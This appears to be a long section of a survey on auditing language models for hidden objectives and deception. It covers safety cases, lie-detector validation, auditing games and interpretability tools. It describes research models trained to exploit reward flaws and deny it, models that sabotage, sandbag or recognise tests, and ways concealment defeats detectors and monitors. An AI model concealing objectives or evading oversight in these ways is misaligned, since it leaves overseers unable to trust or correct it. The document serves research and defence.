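Auditors also need to know how likely their methods are to find a hidden objective, because the model they are auditing may not have one. If they report that it has none, the value of their report depends on that likelihood. A bank explaining a refusal doesn't have this problem, because there is always some reason to give.

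### Three cases

Some of these concerns were present in the pneumonia project, although it did not involve a model trying to hide what it had learned. The researchers choosing a model needed a correct account of what it had learned, including the asthma rule, even though a doctor would reject that rule as medicine. They also worried about other rules they had not noticed, so they already cared about ruling out faults as well as explaining individual predictions.

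The gamed credit score adds an adversary. Past applicants are a poor guide to future ones, who may choose their inputs to suit the formula, so the lender has to consider what applicants could submit as well as what they usually do. Here too the warning is for the lender, because the applicant already knows about the trick. According to Lipton, FICO used logistic regression partly because people can interpret it, and applicants gamed the scores anyway. Nothing in the model is hidden in this case, so a correct account of the formula is easy to get, but predicting how people will respond to it is hard.

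The third case is an experiment in which researchers trained an assistant to exploit flaws in its reward signal, the automatic score that guides its training, and to deny doing so. All four differences apply. The finding is for auditors. The assistant conceals its objective of exploiting these flaws, so a user who asks about it may get a convincing but false answer. One clear example could show that this assistant has the objective, but no number of good answers to ordinary requests would prove that another assistant lacks it. However, the concealment was artificial because the researchers had to train the assistant to do it.

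Of the four differences, only concealment by the model is absent from both older cases. The other three appeared there in a weaker form, and the laboratories made them more demanding.

### Safety cases

Developers still have to turn a finding about a model into a decision. Some have adopted the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as that a company's staff can use a model without it causing severe harm. The authors break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a safety case about misalignment could use:

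- Inability: the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Tests of its capabilities supply the evidence.
- Control: if the model tried, the developer would notice and stop it. Testers check this by making a model behave as harmfully as they can and seeing whether the safeguards hold.
- Incentives: the training process leads the model to pursue the intended goal. It is hard to show that this will remain true in situations unlike those in training.
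- Understanding: the developer knows the model's internals well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every possible input.

Interpretability would be the main support only for an argument from understanding. In a basic version, researchers identify an internal process that becomes active before the model deceives anyone, and a monitor blocks the output whenever that process is active. The argument works if harmful deception always involves that process, the monitor always detects it, and the block comes in time. Interpretability would have to establish the first premise, which is difficult because it also covers kinds of deception that researchers have never observed. Shah and colleagues add that an advanced chat model probably has many internal concepts about what its users believe and how its answers affect them. Most of these will be harmless or useful,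 and they may be hard to tell apart from the ones involved in harmful deception.

Interpretability can also help in smaller ways with the other arguments. Evidence that a model was not sandbagging would strengthen a claim of inability, and a probe can serve as a low-compute monitor in an argument from control.

Someone also has to understand the finished safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a coherent safety case may no longer be a sign that anyone understands it, because developers increasingly work under time pressure and use AI to produce documents. They propose that decision-makers state what they understand and show that they can explain the argument, make predictions from it and challenge it. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them. So it still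 matters whether a person can follow an explanation, but safety work also requires evidence that the explanation is correct.

### How much weight interpretability carries

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were "currently far from" a safety case based on understanding. They rated various techniques by how much confidence each gives in its conclusions. They gave low ratings to probes and sparse autoencoders, among others, and medium ratings to two approaches that trace a behaviour to particular parts of a model. They rated none of the techniques high. Analysing a network's parameters directly could give more confidence, but it has worked mostly on small or toy models.

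Low confidence in an interpretability tool is enough for some purposes. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, testers took 35% less time to find inputs that made a model fail when the words that most affected the model were highlighted. A weak tool is useful there because testers can confirm each failure by running the input. A decision to release a model requires high confidence because the decision may depend on the tool having missed nothing.

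The value of a clean result follows from how probable that result would be if the problem were present:

odds of absence after the audit = odds before × P(clean result | absent) / P(clean result | present)

Suppose auditors start with odds of 9 to 1 that a model has no hidden objective, and their method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 80% of hidden objectives, a clean result multiplies the odds by 1/0.2, or 5, and raises them to 45 to 1. If it detects 10%, a clean result raises the odds only to 10 to 1.

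In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues across many situations while trying to avoid discovery. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks investigating the model. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have caught a goal active in a broad range of contexts. It did not think they were likely to catch one active only in contexts they had not studied. In the rest of the report, Anthropic therefore assumes that rare misbehaviour of this kind may exist, and relies partly on monitoring and security to limit the harm.

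The investigation was one of seven lines of evidence for the claim that the model could not hide such goals from its testers. Another was that the model made too many careless mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and deleting files by accident, to keep a secret reliably. When researchers told it to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them alone, and compared this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people.

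Interpretability also made Anthropic's behavioural evidence more credible. The company ran most of its important evaluations both normally and with steering meant to stop the model from recognising that it was being tested.

Research on safety cases also concentrates on behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence by type and lists six core references for mechanistic evidence and more than two dozen for evidence from tests, user studies and similar sources. These counts are only a rough guide to how much weight each type carries, since they measure how often researchers discuss it.

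Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows some weaknesses of behavioural evidence. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Scheming of that kind would require both great stealth and awareness of its situation, and tests suggested that the model fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether the test results would be more likely if the company's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model could not reliably do what these particular tests required. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use, because the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks and could not directly show that dangerous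 internal capabilities were absent. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

Better evidence from the model's internals could narrow that gap, but it would not complete the case. The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind counted as severe harm, which tools the model could use or how staff would supervise it. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment, and even a perfect test for hidden objectives would not have prevented that kind of accident.

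Arguments from inability are also getting harder to make as models improve. Shah and colleagues expected in 2025 that these arguments might soon stop applying. Axios reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, that Anthropic had become less confident in one of its assessments of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in models' capabilities. A developer who can no longer show that a model is too weak to cause serious harm has to show that it will not try, or that the safeguards would stop it.

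## What it means to detect a hidden objective or deception

To show that a model will not try to cause harm, a developer has to find out what, if anything, it is trying to do. Auditors look for hidden objectives and for deception. These often occur together, but a model can deceive without a hidden objective, as when it bluffs in a card game only because its user asked it to win, and it can pursue a hidden objective for months without saying anything false. Both are easy to confuse with more ordinary faults.

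| Term | What happens | What it assumes about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Error or hallucination | The model states a falsehood because it has nothing better to go on | No goal, and no belief that the statement is false |
| Sycophancy | The model says what someone would like to hear | Sometimes a picture of what that person prefers |
| Openly stated bad goal | The model pursues a harmful aim and admits it when asked | A goal |
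| Hidden objective | The model pursues an aim in many settings and does not admit it when asked | A goal |
| Strategic deception | The model misleads someone because this serves an aim | A goal, and beliefs about what the other person will think |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does badly on a test | An ability, and a reason to hide it |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises a test as a test | Information about its situation, but no particular goal |

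### One false sentence with three possible causes

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The user could receive this same sentence in three different cases. The model may have no accurate information and produce a plausible claim. It may have learned that the evidence is mixed but agree with the user anyway, because raters rewarded agreement during its training. Or it may have the objective of keeping the user engaged, which the user's belief in the supplement would help it achieve.

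Shi and colleagues call all of these deception, which they define as producing outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs. This definition applies whether or not a model has beliefs or intentions. Only the chatbot whose objective is to keep its user engaged is strategically deceptive. For that label, they require evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents misleading the person as a way to advance it, and chooses its output on that basis.

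Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define the term similarly, as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. They credit the definition to earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues. They focus on strategic deception because developers can measure flattery with ordinary tests and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against the tests.

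A model is usually said to lie if it states something it believes to be false, whatever its purpose. A lie therefore need not deceive anyone, and a model can also deceive using only true statements, as a car seller does by mentioning only the facts that help the sale. A perfect lie detector would miss this kind of deception, and benchmarks rarely test for it. Of the 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all test for made-up content, but only 18% test for omission and three touch on true statements that mislead.

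These definitions of lying and strategic deception depend on what a model believes. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. This works well for animals. A hungry dog's goal is obvious, so its movements show where it thinks the food is. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both the goal and the belief. In a conversation the model also only talks, so they have no other behaviour to compare with its words.

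### Two definitions of an objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including some it did not meet in training. The model need not represent the objective internally. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. Marks and colleagues trained the assistant described earlier, which exploits flaws in its reward signal. They gave it information about 52 invented flaws and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which would not be expected if it had only learned 47 separate habits.

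In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues look for a system's objective in its internal structure. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. If training produces a network that does search, they call the objective it uses in that search its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from its behavioural objective, which is whatever its actions appear to serve.

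They illustrate a mistaken objective with an agent that learns to find the door in mazes. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. A maze with a blue door and other red objects would distinguish the two. The agent that seeks red things has an objective nobody intended, but it is not deceiving anyone. Its developers can discover the fault by changing the colour of the doors, if they think to try that.

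### Two models that pass every test

New test conditions may not help if the agent understands what its developers are looking for. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent on a small grid that wants to reach corner B, although its developers want it to reach corner A. The agent runs five times, and training stops after the second run. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training changes its objective to A. Heading straight for B gets it there only once, while going to A twice preserves its objective and lets it reach B in the remaining three runs. If the agent knows these rules, it will go to A during training, just as an agent that wanted A would.

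Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It can occur only if the model has an objective that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, has some idea of what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. They note that showing these conditions are possible does not show that they are likely.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the argument in a general form. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about how a model would act in every situation, including situations that no test covers. A test produces some data D. Its data cannot distinguish the hypotheses if

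P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′)

for every D that the test could produce. An auditor who applies Bayes' rule to such data ends up with the same odds between θ and θ′ as before, however often they repeat the test.

For this to happen, the test must be finite and record only behaviour, and the model must be able to act differently inside and outside it. Some cue must also indicate, at least roughly, which situation the model is in. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a cue that carries any information about the evaluation. This differs slightly from recognising a test, because a model could recognise a test and behave no differently, or react to the typical formatting of test questions without recognising that it is a test.

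Santos-Grueiro built an example by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro produced this difference deliberately, but needed only ordinary fine-tuning to do it. Behavioural tests can still reveal failures and measure how a model behaves under the conditions tested, so Santos-Grueiro does not dismiss them as useless.

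The assumption about cues is the easiest to challenge. If developers could build tests that a model could not tell from real use, a model with a hidden objective would have to behave well everywhere or risk discovery. The two models' test results also match exactly only if the model with the hidden objective conceals it flawlessly. Anthropic relied on this point when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was too careless to keep a secret from its testers. Evidence from after release may also distinguish the two models, but the one with the hidden objective may already have done harm by then.

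### Whether there is an objective to find

The argument is less worrying if models rarely have stable objectives. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can be split into bias, the consistent part that would appear if the model steadily pursued the wrong goal, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Larger and more capable models are often more incoherent, meaning that variance accounts for a greater share of their errors. Such failures resemble industrial accidents, and an auditor who looked for one objective behind them would not find it. Hubinger and colleagues had assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but said this assumption needed more work. However, a model could make mostly incoherent mistakes and still have one stable aim that it rarely acts on.

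*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) raises a more philosophical objection. On their view, a model learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and calling those habits a goal is only a way people may choose to classify its behaviour. They add that even an explicit internal objective might be a poor guide to what a system does. For example, a hospital planning system might ask a language model for many plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, it would pick ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing the surgery, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

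Despite this objection, the two agents on the grid still differ. One will go to B when training ends, whether out of a goal or a habit, and its developers need to know that in advance. The objection is more serious for methods that look for an objective inside the model, because a model might behave as if it had an objective without containing anything that corresponds to one.

In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) say that using interpretability against strategic deception probably requires first working out how descriptions of intentions relate to descriptions of algorithms. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line for another to attack an enemy piece. A chess program may play many discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because each one emerges separately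 from its search through possible moves. If deception emerges in this way, its instances may share no signal that a probe could detect. In the comments on Angelou and Smith's post, a critic objected that its wording was too strong, and the reply granted that some intentional states may turn out to have simple internal counterparts.

### Why a deception detector is hard to validate

Even if deception has a common signal, researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on correctly labelled examples. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough such examples of strategic deception, because each label requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

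Some apparent deception may be just a learned response. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets it outside. An experimenter could test this by seeing whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice has probably learned a similar response, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

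Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that takes a prompt for fiction may no more intend to deceive than an actor does. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, in which it plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. The model gave the false answer that the scenario encourages, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and gaze. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer.

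A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity under most questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its false claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Researchers can sometimes label examples as deceptive by reading the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a detector tested only on these examples could be responding only to the written plan. Smith and colleagues also hoped at first to fine-tune a known belief into a model and have it lie about that belief, but researchers would then have to check that the model holds the belief.

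Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to solve this problem in *Did you lie?*. They reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models that mention a secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One assumes that the user is a woman and says it has no information about the user's gender, yet it chooses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. This is better evidence of a belief than a denial alone, but it is available only when the secret shows somewhere. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so the researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can catch.

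Detectors that work on instructed lies often do worse on other kinds. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were spontaneous, so that score mostly reflects instructed lies. On the spontaneous ones, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on how the detector was trained. *Rift* (2026) offers some contrary evidence, since telling a model to conceal its lie left the lie just as detectable. But the model was still following an instruction, and it may not have had any aim of its own to protect.

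*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason for such failures. The researchers gave models questions with a formatting rule that the true answer broke and the false answer obeyed. All but one of the earlier probes they tested did worse than chance, apparently because the probes had learned to track obedience as well as truth. The researchers also avoid the problem of role-play by defining a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. This definition is sensible for protecting users from falsehoods, but it does not identify an intention to deceive.

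Other researchers no longer tell models to lie. *The Point of No Return* (2026) places models in five situations where deception would be advantageous, such as selling a car with faults the buyer cannot see. The experimenters know all the facts, so they can label each answer mechanically. A model might still treat the sale as a game. At a workshop held by the research organisation FAR.AI, participants voted on about 30 ways to test lie detectors, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. Their top choice was a version of the auditing game in which the model has a secret deceptive task and the second team may interrogate it.

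### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose 1% of models have a hidden objective, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden objective is therefore 90/585, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 models the detector clears, 10 have a hidden objective, or about 0.1%.

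Most of the flagged models are innocent, but auditors can investigate them further. A developer is more likely to rely on a negative result, because it seems to permit a release. Written as a probability, the earlier rule for updating on a clean result is

P(hidden objective | cleared) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the probability before the test, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A model that conceals its objective from the detector lowers d. With p at 1% and f at 5%, the results are:

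| Detection rate | Probability if flagged | Probability if cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 0.84% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.00% |

If a detector flags 5% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of models without one, its result carries no information about whether a model has one. If it flagged fewer of the models with a hidden objective and the same share of the others, a negative result would make a hidden objective slightly more likely than before.

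An average detection rate can also hide the problem. Suppose half of the 100 models with hidden objectives conceal them so well that the detector catches only 5% of those models, while it still catches 90% of the rest. It will miss about 48 of the models that conceal well and five of the others, so about nine in ten of the models it misses will be the ones that conceal best. Running the same detector again would do little to find them if the same trick works each time.

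The starting probability matters as well, and nobody knows what it should be for a real model. Cooney and colleagues give a 5% limit as an example of what a safety argument might need to claim. A developer who started at 1% could make that claim without running any test. Starting at 30%, a negative result from a detector with a 90% detection rate would lower the probability to 4.3%, but only to 18% if the true detection rate was 50%.

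Researchers have to estimate the detection rate from test cases, and small choices can change the estimate greatly. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of a deception probe, they found a mistake in how its code set the threshold for raising an alarm. Correcting it reduced the detection rate on one set of role-played lies from 96% to 73%.

Cooney and colleagues also point out that any claim about a deployed model depends on the rate measured in tests still holding after release. A capable model might realise that researchers were evaluating the detector, lie clumsily during the tests, and lie more subtly later. They knew of no direct study of this in lie detection. They think it may be easier to guard against than other kinds of sandbagging, because researchers can check whether a lie has evaded a detector and so can train test models to evade it as well as possible.

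## What audits for hidden objectives have found

Researchers can measure how often audits find hidden objectives by planting one in a model and playing the auditing game with it. Several groups have done this since 2025. Some also compared tools that use a model's internals with tools that use only its behaviour, which shows how much using the internals helps.

### Chocolate in the omelette

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues published an audit of the assistant they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, a second AI that scores a chatbot's answers in imitation of human raters. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on many documents in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. These described the 52 invented flaws as if they were well known. One of the flaws was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one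 for an omelette.

At first the model's answers readily revealed that it was aiming for a high score. Anthropic explains that the researchers therefore trained it never to reveal this aim, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures. When an auditor later asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an open-ended period, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data answered correctly, and the team without the data failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough when it found the few documents about reward models, which listed all the flaws. Shah and colleagues also concluded that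 success had relied heavily on the data.

The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes to find those documents, using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One of them was most active on passages about flaws in reward models. The researchers later found the documents equally well by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so the team could have found them without looking inside the model for knowledge it was concealing.

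The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a behaviour. A search based on the omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. However, the autoencoder's own training data had included the incriminating documents, an advantage that real auditors may lack.

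Marks and colleagues also studied eight auditing techniques while knowing the model's hidden objective. One behavioural technique makes the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The researchers had trained the model to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user, and it sometimes wrote revealing questions in the user's messages. Another technique, prefilling, starts the model's answer with words chosen by the auditor. Anthropic said the work did not show whether interpretability was valuable for audits in practice, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams.

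### Repeating the game

Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic gave the model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. This raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability and data search were both key to finding the objective. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

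In December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replicated the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planting the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. After concealment training, the model almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Two techniques that had produced information about reward-model flaws from the original model failed on the new one: making the model write the user's messages, which had worked in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a third-person account of the assistant's odd behaviour, which had worked in 11.4%.

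The researchers found a trace of the hidden objective inside the new model, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model, which had never processed the planted documents. One feature was active on the documents about the flaws and also when the new model exploited a flaw, whether by quoting a country's population in brackets or by recommending a film for no reason. In the ordinary model, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who came across it might not have thought it suspicious. The researchers already knew the hidden objective when they searched, and because they did not run an auditing game, they could not say whether the feature would have helped a team of auditors.

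### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool may do well on one planted objective because of a quirk in how researchers planted it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

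Sheshadri and colleagues also used two kinds of concealment training. The weaker kind showed the model examples of unrevealing answers, and the stricter kind also penalised confessions. Before any concealment training, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. The stricter training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

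The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. It audited each model 16 times in each configuration. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour, which is a generous standard because the other nine could be wrong.

The most successful tools were scaffolded black-box tools. A second AI writes many varied prompts for one behavioural technique, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results. One such technique is text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant.

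| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped the agent on some models. The five tools included sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stricter concealment training, the agent's success rate was between three and four percentage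 points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

The scaffolded tools were much less effective on harder targets. Text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, a task close to what those models had been trained to do. On models that combined example conversations with strict concealment training, no tool of either kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. The overall averages are therefore a poor guide to how either kind of tool would perform on a model that conceals its aims well.

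Two cases show how much audit results depend on the hidden behaviour. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. On one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, although it found it in 15 with either of two scaffolded behavioural tools. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. When a scaffolded tool made these models write user messages, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the models treated such people. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

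Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases the tool produced misleading evidence. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak agent as well as a weak tool, and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help.

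### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and prepared two benign versions. They did not train the saboteurs to evade detection. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models using the results.

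Bowman identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and put the chance that each benign model was a saboteur below 50%. The audit used no interpretability tools, because the saboteurs sometimes acted openly or stated their intention in their reasoning, and a careful reader could find examples.

The automated agent flagged only one saboteur without his help. It usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but they made little difference to averages over thousands of conversations. The benign models also behaved erratically, which made the averages for two of the saboteurs look normal. So when a model does not try to hide, reading its transcripts better may help more than having access to its activations. Behaviour reveals less when a model deliberately underperforms. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which auditors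 with only black-box access could not identify such models.

### Translating activations into English

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools produce lists of features that somebody has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary prose. Training begins with two copies of the model they want to study, and each step goes as follows:

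1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record the activations h at one layer.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Its attempt is ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains information about the activations. The researchers measure its success as

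share of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. Their finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs, the text sometimes became garbled while the scores kept improving. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by another model, which keeps the output in normal English. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

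Some of the descriptions are false. They may quote phrases that aren't in the text or name a historical source it doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser reads activations rather than tracing the model's mechanisms, and the researchers warn that it might infer things the activations do not contain.

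In one experiment, researchers tested whether the descriptions captured something that influenced behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took a description that mentioned the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is fairly direct evidence that the description had identified a belief the model was using, but the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

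### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the assistant with the chocolate recipes. They gave an agent various combinations of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new method succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the method succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

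In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. Some descriptions named the University of Oxford study that the researchers had invented for the planted documents. The verbaliser's training material included none of these documents, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of the assistant, so its parameters already contained what the assistant had learned. An auditor of a commercial model could also build a verbaliser from a copy of that model.

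This is the clearest case so far in which examining a model's internals revealed a planted objective that conversation and other tools mostly missed. The result depended on which layer the method was trained on, and an auditor might choose the wrong one. A version trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits, but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the early stage of training, search alone did well and the new method added nothing.

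With a detection rate of 15%, a clean result is also only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If the odds against a hidden objective were 9 to 1 before the run, a clean result would raise them only to about 10.6 to 1, even if the method never gave false alarms.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with questions translated into English and answers left in their original language.

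The model also sometimes ignored the results of its own tools. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. References to deception appeared only when it gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. When they traced the model's features with a separate method, they also found that it had calculated the answer in advance.

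It is harder to say how much the method contributed to these diagnoses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at four published cases, including these two, and found that a Claude Opus model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Internal tools were therefore not needed to suggest any of the four causes, though the internal evidence may still have helped the researchers choose among several guesses.

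### Whether a model knows it is being tested

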